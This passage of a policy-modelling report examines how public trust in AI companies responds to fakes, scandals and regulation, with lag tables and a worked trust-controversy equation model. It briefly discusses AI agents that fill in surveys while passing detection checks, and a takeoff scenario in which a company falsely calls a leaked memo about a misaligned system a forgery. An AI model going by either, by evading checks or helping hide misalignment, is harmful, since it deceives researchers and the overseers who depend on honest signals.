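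Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent that passes a survey's checks might still not last on a platform that tracks its members' identity and behavior over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their argument seems a sound objection to the claim that such agents are already widespread, but it doesn't show that they will stay rare. People can also fake answers without AI. NORC's *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* describes a presentation claiming that 40 percent of interviews in surveys without random sampling were probably fraudulent in 2025, mostly because of low-paid workers who fill in surveys in bulk.

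The errors may be biased in AI's favor. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and respondents who failed the AI checks gave much more favorable answers than those who passed. Some of those who failed may have approved because they were using AI to complete the survey themselves. Whether or not this explains the difference, a poll with many such respondents could overstate how favorably the public views AI.

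The best protection is to choose polls that people can't sign up for. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains that Pew picks home addresses at random and sends invitations by mail. Its panelists take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month, while someone who ran five fake accounts on open platforms could in theory earn $30,000. Westwood also thinks samples like Pew's are probably immune. This is another reason to take the starting level of trust from Pew. For polls that let people sign up, the modeler could widen the range by 5 points in each direction and check whether the results are drifting away from those of polls with random samples. Filling gaps in the data by asking an AI what the public thinks would be a mistake, because Pew reports that such estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

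Fake poll answers can also affect politics without changing anyone's trust, because politicians respond to polls. If a scenario includes an attempt to manipulate polls, the model needs separate variables for actual and reported trust.

### Values for the model

The evidence is strongest for persuasion and the liar's dividend, because large randomized experiments measured both. Those experiments did not test how a real accident affects trust in an AI company, so the modeler still has to extrapolate. The evidence that fakes turn people against AI companies, or make them ignore the news, is much weaker.

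| Effect | Direction | Evidence | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in trust after an ordinary harmful fake | Lowers trust | Weak | 0 points | 0 points | 1 point |
| Reduction in all trust shocks because people doubt the news | Weakens good and bad news | Weak | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Reduction in a shock when a company calls a real document fake | Protects trust | Good for politicians | 0% | 20% | 25% |
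| Reduction in a shock when a company calls a real video fake | Protects trust | Mixed | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Change in trust a month after a mass persuasion campaign | Either | Good for single conversations | −2 points | 0 points | +2 points |

The high value for documents comes from the first liar's dividend experiment, in which the share of people who would not support the politician fell by about a quarter. The high value for video assumes that people eventually doubt video as readily as they doubted text in 2022.

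The liar's dividend matters most in a short takeoff, because a false denial only has to last until politics stops mattering. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have to discredit the leaked memo for only two months. If it called the memo a forgery and investigators needed ten weeks to authenticate it, the rest of the shock to trust would come too late to affect the outcome. In a five-year takeoff, the same lie would probably lose the company more trust than it saved.

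## From public distrust to binding constraints

A company can lose most of the public's trust and carry on as before. Distrust slows it down only if people want a particular rule, officials think the issue is worth their time, and someone with legal power adopts the rule. The rule then has to survive lobbying, lawsuits and the next election. Americans have wanted rules for AI for years, but their demands have mostly stalled in Congress and have succeeded where voters could decide directly.

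### Whether distrust makes people want rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that people who distrust the government are more likely to support giving it more power over companies. The researchers compared attitudes and regulations in up to 57 countries. Starting a business takes more official steps in countries where more people say you can't be too careful in dealing with others, and distrust accounts for about a third of the variation. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely than people who trusted them to think a planned economy might sometimes be preferable. People who distrusted their own government were also 3 points more likely to think so than people who trusted it. The researchers' explanation is that people would rather have corrupt officials restrain dishonest businesses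 than have nobody restrain them.

These are correlations, and the link between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. But the result matches American polls on AI, in which most people lack confidence in the government as a regulator and want it to regulate anyway.

For a model, the size of distrust's effect on support for regulation matters more than its direction. The central estimate for a major scandal is a 6-point fall in trust. If everyone who stops trusting AI companies becomes 8 points more likely to want regulation, national support rises by only about half a point. Support also has little room to rise. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted government rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a collection of polls from Public Citizen, an advocacy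 group that favors regulation. A scandal therefore creates little new demand for rules and affects politics mainly by making the issue more salient, which gives officials a reason to act on existing demand.

Aghion and colleagues also argue that regulation affects trust. In their model, people who expect strict rules and bribery have less reason to behave honestly, so a country can get stuck with heavy regulation and low trust. After communism collapsed, removing the rules didn't help in the short run. Over the next decade, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points relative to OECD countries, and people wanted more state ownership of business. A modeler therefore shouldn't assume that passing or repealing a law will restore trust.

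### How policy follows opinion

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which signals for more heat until the room is warm enough. Applied to regulation, the idea is:

demand for more regulation = regulation people prefer − regulation they already have

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, the public prefers 60, and current law is at 20. Demand for stricter rules is the gap between the two, 40. If Congress passes a law that raises strictness to 45, demand falls to 15, even though people distrust the companies as much as ever. If a frightening new model then raises the preferred level to 75, demand doubles to 30.

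Wlezien tested the idea on American federal spending on defense and five social programs. When Congress appropriated more money for something, public support for further increases fell. People's preferred level of spending also changed over time. For defense, he estimated that level from how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

The thermostat model has fit AI poorly so far. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, which should have reduced demand for more regulation. But in the YouGov polls that Public Citizen cites, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of the AI industry rose 15 points to 72 percent in the year to September 2024. Either the amount of regulation people wanted rose faster than the actual amount, or most people never heard about the order. Wlezien expects the public to adjust only where policy is clear and salient, and an executive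 order about safety testing is neither. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, also limit the thermostat to partisan issues. AI regulation isn't clearly partisan yet, since 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in the Gallup survey wanted rules even if they slowed development. A modeler who uses the thermostat should let only well-publicized laws reduce demand.

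Most policies hardly change for years and then change a lot, which also doesn't fit the steady adjustment a thermostat suggests. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute this pattern to limited attention. Congress can seriously consider only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists and interest groups, who make minor adjustments. These communities keep control as long as outsiders accept a favorable image of their subject. Nuclear power's supporters controlled policy while people associated it with progress and expertise, but lost control once opponents had made people think of danger instead.

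Policy can then change quickly. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings about it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

AI fits only part of this pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. McGuire notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 in 2025. But only about 1 percent of Americans name technology as the most important problem, so legislators are acting without the mass concern that accompanied legislation in 1968.

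If Baumgartner and colleagues are right, a model should keep policy nearly constant until salience passes a threshold and then change it sharply, rather than add a little regulation for every point of distrust. The new rules should also stay in force when salience falls, because the agencies Congress creates during a burst of attention usually outlast it.

Accidents can trigger the burst. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change political agendas. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass a law on cleaning up oil spills. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed one in August 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its invisible effects and to a debate that was already polarized. An AI system that shut down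 hospitals would resemble the oil spill. A leaked memo about a misaligned system would be more like Three Mile Island, because there would be no visible damage.

The *Exxon Valdez* case also suggests that having a bill ready matters. Legislators had argued about the details for fourteen years, so they needed only a reason to settle. After an AI disaster in 2027, Congress would have several draft bills to work from, compared with almost none in 2022.

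### Whether ordinary people's opinions count

All of this assumes that politicians care what ordinary people think. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page challenged this assumption in a 2014 study of almost 1,800 proposed changes to American policy. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence once you account for the preferences of affluent people and organized interest groups. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, points out that affluent and average people mostly want the same things in Gilens and Page's own data. Average citizens therefore often get the policy they want, but according to Gilens and Page, only because richer people want it too.

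Peter Enns, another political scientist, argues that the underlying finding is a statistical mistake. Gelman published an exchange with him about it in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026). Gilens's original analysis used only policies on which income groups disagreed. A reader of the blog gives an example of why this can mislead. Suppose officials weigh rich and poor people equally, so a proposal's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. A proposal backed by 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich has a 50 percent chance, and so does one backed by 70 percent of the poor and 30 percent of the rich. Someone who looked only at these two would conclude that the poor have no influence, because their support rose by 40 points without changing the chance of passing. Their influence appears only when you include proposals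 that both groups like or both dislike.

Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political picture much. Enns himself finds that, at a given level of support, policies are more likely to pass if affluent people like them more than others do. The data also don't show how much influence the very rich have, because "affluent" in these studies means roughly the top 10 or 20 percent. This gap is serious for AI, where the main opponents of regulation include billionaires. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

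A modeler can reasonably assume that public opinion has some influence, but less when the industry opposes it. The events of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much industry opposition reduces that influence.

### What drove the constraints of 2025 and 2026

Public opinion had its clearest effect in local votes, where voters decided directly. On November 3, 2026, the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had called for a national moratorium on building data centers, as McGuire reports, but Congress has not passed one. This difference is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' argument that policy reflects the public's priorities more closely where fewer institutions can block a decision, and that a campaign that fails in one place can try another.

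The votes are only partial evidence of distrust in AI companies. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. People might have voted against an aluminum smelter for the same reasons. This is another reason to model opposition to local data centers separately from trust in the companies.

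In the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 57 percent of local elected officials thought they were unlikely to make AI policy in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to do so. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, mostly because Republican support rose from 43 to 68 percent. The most likely reason is the release of ChatGPT between the surveys.

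Public opinion probably also influenced the attorneys general who sued OpenAI, since voters elect the attorney general in most states. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, less than three weeks before the midterms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. In a May 2025 poll in Public Citizen's collection, 85 percent of registered voters were concerned about the effect of chatbots on children and teenagers. But the complaints also describe specific harms, including suicides, so the states might have sued even a popular company. A lawsuit can create a binding constraint without a new law, but only if the states win or the company settles.

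Security concerns drove the strictest federal action. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and kept them off the market until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The administration showed little sign of trying to please voters. Export controls are a national security tool, and The Information reported that by November officials were refusing to release information about the testing framework, which they would presumably have publicized if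 they wanted credit for being tough on AI.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is harder to explain. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The best explanation is that the companies wanted the accord, and public opinion made it easier for a reluctant president to agree. The companies had been asking for oversight, and a voluntary accord is much milder than the bills in Congress. The president signed it five weeks before an election.

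In Congress, public demand has produced proposals but no law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three of these proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
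- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

In a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 73 percent of respondents supported requiring a government board's approval for AI, with identical support in both parties. Polls have shown such majorities for almost two years, but this support hasn't been enough to produce a binding requirement.

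Public opinion seems to be better at stopping Congress from weakening rules than at getting it to pass new ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. When supporters tried to attach a similar ban to a defense bill that autumn, a poll cited by Public Citizen found 57 percent of Americans opposed and 19 percent in favor. The White House still made overriding state rules a focus of the AI policy framework it released in March 2026. Governors and child safety groups also lobbied against the ban, so public opinion wasn't the only influence. But a bill is easier to block than to pass, because its supporters have to win in both houses and then persuade the president, while its opponents need to win only one vote.

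The European Union shows that industry can also win. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, citing late technical standards and the burden on businesses. Nothing suggests that European voters had asked for a delay. But national politicians were receptive to the industry's case. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analyzed, even social democrats leaned toward promoting AI at work over restricting it. Lobbying and worries about competitiveness probably led to the proposal.

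### How long the lag is

Measuring the regulatory lag requires a starting date. Because opinion rarely changes in one day, the date of an accident or a product launch can serve as the starting date. For the local votes, the lag can start between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, when opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points.

| Constraint | Start of the lag | When the constraint took effect | Lag |
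|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in California | Accident, October 2023 | October 2023 | 3 weeks |
| Local votes against data centers | Rise in local opposition, early spring to summer 2026 | November 2026 | 3–8 months |
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| First state AI laws after ChatGPT | ChatGPT, November 2022 | During 2023 (passage) | Up to 13 months |
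| US oil spill law | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | August 1990 (passage) | 17 months |
| California's law on advanced AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | January 2026 | 37 months |
| Federal power to block dangerous models | Poll showing 73% support, January 2025 | December 2028, if the SAFE AI Act passes in June 2027 | 47 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2026, or December 2027 with the delay | 64–80 months |

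A few of the local campaigns must have begun before the summer, so the real lag is probably closer to 8 months than 3. The 2023 state laws were narrow, and many covered only the government's own use of AI. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 bills that year and passed 14, or 7 percent. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI in September 2024, after several companies lobbied against it, and signed a milder one a year later. The lobbying delayed the law by a year and weakened it, but did not stop it.

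The European figure starts from an official proposal, so it leaves out the time it took for public concern to lead to one. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that just passing the Act took more than three years and that amending it will be difficult.

The table makes regulation look faster than it is, because a demand that never becomes law has no lag to measure. If nine countries out of ten never passed an AI law and the tenth passed one in a year, the average measured lag would be one year. A modeler therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that public demand leads to no constraint. That chance is large for federal legislation, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

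Even so, institutions differ far too much for one average delay to represent them all. A regulator with existing powers took three weeks, and a new federal law would take years. If a takeoff lasted from July to December 2027 and the SAFE AI Act passed on the first day, most of its measures would still start a year too late.

### What each constraint slows

Constraints can apply to data center construction, public model releases, workplace use of AI, or research inside AI companies. Only limits on construction and internal research could do much to slow the takeoff itself, and the public has so far had much more success opposing construction than research.

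**Data center construction.** Limits on construction reduce the computing power available for training and experiments. The Centre for Future Generations cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3 a year. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, the combined growth is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year. If local refusals cut compute growth to 3 times a year, which would be an extraordinary success for the movement, combined growth would fall to 9 times a year, and progress that used to take 12 months would take about 14. The delay would be longer if having less compute for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress, which seems likely.

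The effect is also delayed. If a data center takes two years to build, refusing one in November 2026 doesn't reduce computing power until late 2028. Builders can go elsewhere, too. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay on the politics of AI, reports that people in the industry expect moratoria to push construction into other countries. If four fifths of the refused projects found another site, the modeler should count only the remaining fifth as lost, plus the delay to the others from moving.

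When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models for 19 days, customers lost access, but the order didn't stop Anthropic's researchers from working on the next model. A ban on release could even speed up research for a while, because computers that had served customers would be free for experiments. A long ban would slow it by cutting off revenue. The suits against OpenAI would also mainly affect products, for example by requiring stronger protections for children.

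Politicians discuss restrictions on workplace AI such as limits on monitoring workers, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and taxes on robots. These measures would slow job losses and so reduce one cause of distrust. They would barely affect AI research unless they also covered AI companies' use of AI to replace their own programmers. A union agreement restricting that use would hinder a fast takeoff much more than a similar agreement at an insurance company.

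**Research inside companies.** The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities grow would directly constrain the takeoff. Such limits have popular support. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, 64 percent of adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But people can't see research, so they have no local decision to vote on and can't tell whether a company is complying. A limit on research therefore depends on the slowest and least reliable institution in the table.

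| Source of the constraint | What it mainly slows | Effect on research inside companies | Lag in months: central (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency action by an executive or regulator | Public release | Little, if brief | 1 (0.7–11) |
| Local vote | Data center construction | Moderate, after about two years | 6 (3–8) |
| State law | Public release and workplace use | Little | 24 (12–37) |
| Federal law | Whatever Congress chooses | Potentially large | 48 (17–never) |

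The ranges come from the measured cases. The central values for local votes and state laws are roughly the midpoints. The central value for federal law follows the SAFE AI Act's possible timetable. The one for emergency action follows the Cruise case, because an emergency order is more like a permit suspension than like Biden's long policy document.

### Protest and violence

People can also put pressure on developers without going through the law. Peaceful protests against advanced AI have been tiny so far. Transformer describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *AI 2027* has 10,000 people protesting in Washington by the end of 2026.

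Violence has come from even fewer people and attracted far more attention. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the danger of human extinction from AI. Within two days, they arrested two other people over shots fired outside the same house. *AI populism's warning shots* describes an attack earlier that month in the Indianapolis area, in which someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". None of these attacks injured anyone.

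A handful of attackers reveal little about public opinion. The reaction online was more worrying, because many people joked about the attack on Altman or praised it under their own names. But people who comment on such news aren't a random sample either. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the violence immediately.

There is no evidence yet that violence has changed a law or delayed an AI model. It could plausibly make constraints either more or less likely. A councilman who has seen what happened to Gibson may vote against the next data center, which would be a binding constraint that nobody could predict from opinion polls. But an attack can also win sympathy for its target and make peaceful critics look dangerous. The modeler should leave the average effect at zero and treat a serious attack as a separate, optional event in the scenario. A given level of distrust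 shouldn't automatically trigger an attack, because the number of people willing to shoot at a house can't be inferred from national polls.

### Development in secret

A backlash might make AI companies more secretive instead of slower. If every release brings protests, lawsuits and a possible government order, a company has a reason to keep its best models for its own researchers. Attacks on executives and data centers also give it a good excuse to say less about where its people and computers are.

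It is a reasonable guess that public distrust would make AI companies more secretive, but no company is known to have hidden its work because of public anger. Companies have withheld information for other reasons. Leading companies already hold back their most advanced models, as McGuire reports, because they fear misuse, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping its competitors.

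Secrecy would change the feedback loop by hiding the events people react to. Trust might hold steady for a year while a lab's systems became far more powerful, then collapse when someone leaked a document. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find large data centers but can't show what a company is training in them. Voters would probably keep opposing the data centers, which they could still see.

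An AI company can't keep its models secret indefinitely, because it needs customers to pay for its computing power. It can afford to hide a model for six months if its older products still sell well. Hiding everything for five years would require a government willing to pay, and that government would probably want control as well. In a takeoff simulation, a constraint on public release should therefore widen the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that the public can see, and the gap should shrink again as the companies run short of money.

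## Writing the feedback as equations, with a worked example

Lai, Liang and Huang's model of AI governance has one equation for trust and one for controversy, and each variable affects the other. A modeler can reduce it to one representative person, work out by hand how long a shock lasts, and then add a monthly chance that a binding constraint passes. Nobody has estimated the inputs from data on trust in AI companies, so every input in the worked example is illustrative.

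### The two equations

The first equation gives each person's trust at the next step:

next trust = A × W × T + (I − A) × T₁ + B × S

T lists everyone's current trust, and W records who listens to whom, so W × T gives, for each person, the average trust of the people they listen to. A is how closely people follow that average. T₁ is the level of trust each person tends to return to, and I − A is how strongly their trust is pulled back to that level (I is the matrix version of 1). S is how much controversy each person currently perceives, and B is how much their trust reacts to it.

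The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed everything in this equation except the last term. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated their model for small and medium-size groups. That is better support than most models of opinion have, but a country is much larger, and most of its people will never discuss AI companies with each other.

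The second equation gives the amount of controversy at the next step:

next S = μ + the sum over all past steps of γ^age × (α × trust then + β × controversy then)

Here μ is the background level of controversy. Controversy in each past step adds to this level, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that contribution fades. If γ is 0.5, the contribution halves each month. β is how much one controversy leads to more controversy, for example because a reporter looking into one accident hears about another. Hawkes processes, which are used to model earthquakes and epidemics, use the same idea. α is the effect of trust on later controversy.

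### One representative person

If everyone is alike, W drops out. Lai and colleagues also collect the whole sum over past steps into one number, H, the memory of controversy. That leaves three short lines:

next T = aT + (1 − a)T₁ + bS

next H = αT + (γ + β)H + βμ

S = μ + H

In this example, each step is a month, and the parameters are a = 0.7, b = −0.03, α = 0.05, β = 0.4, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. These are close to values that Lai and colleagues chose for their simulations, except that their b is positive for some people. Trust starts at 41 percent, the highest value consistent with Pew's poll. Controversy has no natural unit.

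T₁ shouldn't also be 41. With these inputs, controversy settles at 21 units even when nothing unusual is happening, and that holds trust 2.1 points below T₁. So T₁ has to be 43.1 for trust to stay where it is:

0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 43.1 − 0.03 × 21 = 41

A modeler who set T₁ to 41 would see trust drift down to 39 before any events occurred in the scenario, and might mistake the decline for a prediction.

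### How long a shock lasts

Let x be the gap between trust and its resting level, and y the same gap for the memory of controversy. The constants cancel, which leaves:

next x = ax + by

next y = αx + (γ + β)y

Now look for a pattern in which both gaps shrink by the same factor, λ, every month. Replacing "next x" with λx and "next y" with λy, and then eliminating x and y, gives:

(a − λ)(γ + β − λ) = αb

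This is a quadratic equation with two roots. Shocks fade if both roots are smaller than 1 in size, and the larger root sets the pace of the slowest part. With the inputs above, γ + β is 0.9 and αb is −0.0015, so the roots are about 0.892 and 0.708. The time for the slowest part to shrink by 63 percent, which is a reasonable reading of "most", is:

recovery time = −1 ÷ ln(larger root)

That comes to about 9 months. If γ + β is 0.98 instead, the larger root is about 0.975 and recovery takes about 39 months, because past controversy fades by only 2 percent each month, compared with 10 percent when γ + β is 0.9.

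Modeling the public as one person probably doesn't distort the results much. Lai and colleagues compared random networks, echo chambers and networks centered on one influencer, with 50 random draws. With γ + β at 0.85, the larger root stayed between 0.8488 and 0.8495 in all of them. Lai and colleagues can guarantee a small network effect only when the memory of controversy fades clearly more slowly than trust returns to its baseline, as it does here.

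The recovery time describes the tail of a shock, so it can be a misleading guide to when trust will return. Suppose an event knocks 6 points off trust but leaves no memory of controversy. Trust regains about two thirds of the loss in three months. Suppose instead that an accident adds 100 units to the memory of controversy. Trust falls by 3 points in the first month and keeps falling until the fifth, when it is 6.3 points down. It then takes another 12 months to regain 63 percent of the loss. The 100 units were chosen to bring the fall close to the 6-point central estimate for a major scandal.

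### Fragile high trust and stable low trust

The equation for λ contains a, b, α, β and γ, but not T₁, μ or the current level of trust. Lai and colleagues conclude that a society with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable.

In one hypothetical country, 80 percent of people trust AI companies, and γ + β is 0.98 because newspapers return to every scandal for years. In another, 20 percent trust them and γ + β is 0.8. A shock takes about 39 months to fade in the first country and about 4 in the second. The second country is stable only in that it quickly returns to distrusting the companies. Lai and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee fairness or legitimacy.

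This result is a useful warning against treating a high poll number as a safety margin, but it follows from the model being linear, meaning that it adds up fixed multiples of its variables. In any linear model, the level has no effect on how fast a shock fades. A real public might well behave differently at 80 percent trust than at 20 percent. For example, the people who still trust an unpopular industry could be unusually loyal, or a trusted industry could have further to fall.

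### Estimating how long controversy persists

A modeler would like to estimate γ + β from data on past incidents, because recovery time depends heavily on it. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) explains why this is difficult. The usual measure is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Sornette simulated systems in which the ratio was usually 0.65 but temporarily rose to 1.35. The ratio averaged 0.79 over time, but a standard method that assumes a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96.

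In Lai and colleagues' model, the branching ratio is β ÷ (1 − γ). If γ is 0.5, then γ + β is about 0.9 when the ratio is 0.79 and 0.98 when it is 0.96. A single scandalous season in the data could therefore raise the estimated recovery time from 8 or 9 months to 39.

A ratio above 1 can make sense for a while. Sornette points out that activity then grows exponentially but stays finite over any finite period, and that every epidemic wave begins this way. So a scenario could raise γ + β above 1 for two months after a leak, but it would then have to bring it back down. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), a study of the popularity of online videos, notes that human attention is bound to run out. Growing coverage also doesn't prove that a scandal is still feeding itself. In Sornette's reconstruction of a 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, transmission collapsed before the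 number of new cases peaked.

Databases of AI incidents could supply the background level, μ, though they differ in what they count. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *RiskNet* (2026), which groups news reports automatically, found 54,386. Almost 30 percent of those appeared in only one news report each, and only about 3.5 percent appeared in more than 20. A constant μ represents such uneven coverage badly, so it would be better to keep μ low and add an occasional large shock at random.

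Incident counts can also rise because people are paying more attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search trends to separate this from a real increase in harm, and corrects for reports that arrive months after the event. Search trends would also help explain why trust recovers slowly. Swapping the values of a and γ + β leaves both roots unchanged, so if trust takes 15 months to recover, the reason could be that controversy lingers, or that people are slow to revise their opinions after it has died down. It would be hard to tell which from a poll of trust alone.

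The earlier central estimates, 3 months for salience and 15 for trust, imply slow revision. If H stands for salience, γ + β is about 0.72 and a is about 0.93, nearly the reverse of the example. I'd use these values for a real scenario and the example's values to show how the model works.

### The sign of α

Lai and colleagues describe degraded trust as making later controversies more likely or more severe. But in their equation, more trust produces more controversy when α is positive, as it is in their simulations. This may be because people who rely on a system notice when it fails, but the resulting feedback loop is very different from the one they describe. When trust falls after an accident, controversy falls too, which helps trust recover, so the loop corrects itself.

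Their simulation of a collapse in trust has a further problem. They also made b positive, so controversies raise trust. The model does run away when β passes about 0.5, but because every input is positive, trust can only run away upward.

Some evidence supports reversing α. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad events affected trust more than good ones, as Slovic had found for nuclear power. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, which later summarized the study, reports that people's existing beliefs also affected how much importance they gave to good and bad news. It describes a general tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. If so, a public that distrusts AI companies will give more weight to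 an accident than a trusting public would, and low trust will raise controversy.

There is also an argument for the original sign. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking less often on what a partner does, and it warns that companies could shift increasing risks onto their users. That would be easier if the public had stopped checking, so high trust could eventually lead to more accidents. Both effects may be real, but this one needs time for risks to build up, whereas a distrustful public can react to an accident the same day. I think the reversed sign is clearly the better choice for a takeoff of under a year. For a long one, a modeler could try both.

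Simply making α negative would produce a negative amount of controversy. It works better to let controversy depend on distrust:

next H = α(100 − T) + (γ + β)H + βμ

With the same inputs, controversy now settles at 30 units, and T₁ has to be 44 to keep trust at 41. Low trust raises controversy and controversy lowers trust, so each makes the other worse. Setting λ to 1 in the earlier equation shows where shocks stop fading. They fade only while:

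(1 − a)(1 − γ − β) > αb

where αb now means the size of the product, without its minus sign. The term 1 − a is how strongly trust returns to its baseline each month, and 1 − γ − β is how much controversy dies down by itself. Their product has to exceed the strength of the loop. In the example the left side is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.0015, so the loop would have to be 20 times stronger before a shock grew instead of fading.

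The margin shrinks quickly as controversy becomes more persistent. At γ + β = 0.98 the left side is 0.006, and at 0.995 it is 0.0015, exactly the limit. With the original sign and the same other inputs, the system would be stable even with γ + β slightly above 1.

| γ + β | Recovery time, original sign | Recovery time, reversed sign | Lowest trust after a 100-unit accident, reversed sign | Trust after 60 months, reversed sign |
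|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 months | 10 months | 34.6% (month 5) | 41.0% |
| 0.98 | 39 months | 67 months | 32.4% (month 9) | 36.8% |

The last two columns assume that trust rests at 41 percent before the accident. The sign has little effect on recovery time when controversy fades quickly, but it adds more than two years when controversy fades slowly.

### What a linear model leaves out

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear, leaves out random shocks and hasn't been calibrated against real data. Because the model is linear, a larger accident that added 1,000 units would take trust from 41 percent to about minus 23 percent. The modeler has to keep trust between 0 and 100 percent, and should probably cap H as well.

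With a single b, good and bad news also have equally strong effects, contrary to Slovic's asymmetry. The modeler could use a larger b when controversy is above its resting level than when it is below, but it's easy to make the difference too large. Trust sometimes recovers quickly. In Eurobarometer surveys, British trust in the people who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999 and then rose sharply by 2002.

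The most serious omission may be that trust has only one resting level. Every shock either fades completely or grows forever, so the model can't represent a public that settles permanently at a lower level of trust. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) presents a model that can, in which a government agency uses AI to review grant proposals. Scientists can cooperate, refuse to review, flood the agency with proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public can accept the AI reviews, reject them or sue. People copy strategies that seem to be working for others.

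In this model, legitimacy almost always ends up either complete or gone. Ray ran it 100 times from the same starting point, with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public, so only chance differed between runs. Legitimacy recovered fully in 38 runs and collapsed in 62. The runs lasted thousands of steps, but the outcome was settled within the first few hundred. A faster gain in legitimacy from public acceptance, such as a consultation might bring, affected the outcome, but how quickly the agency could repair its legitimacy made no difference in the settings Ray tested.

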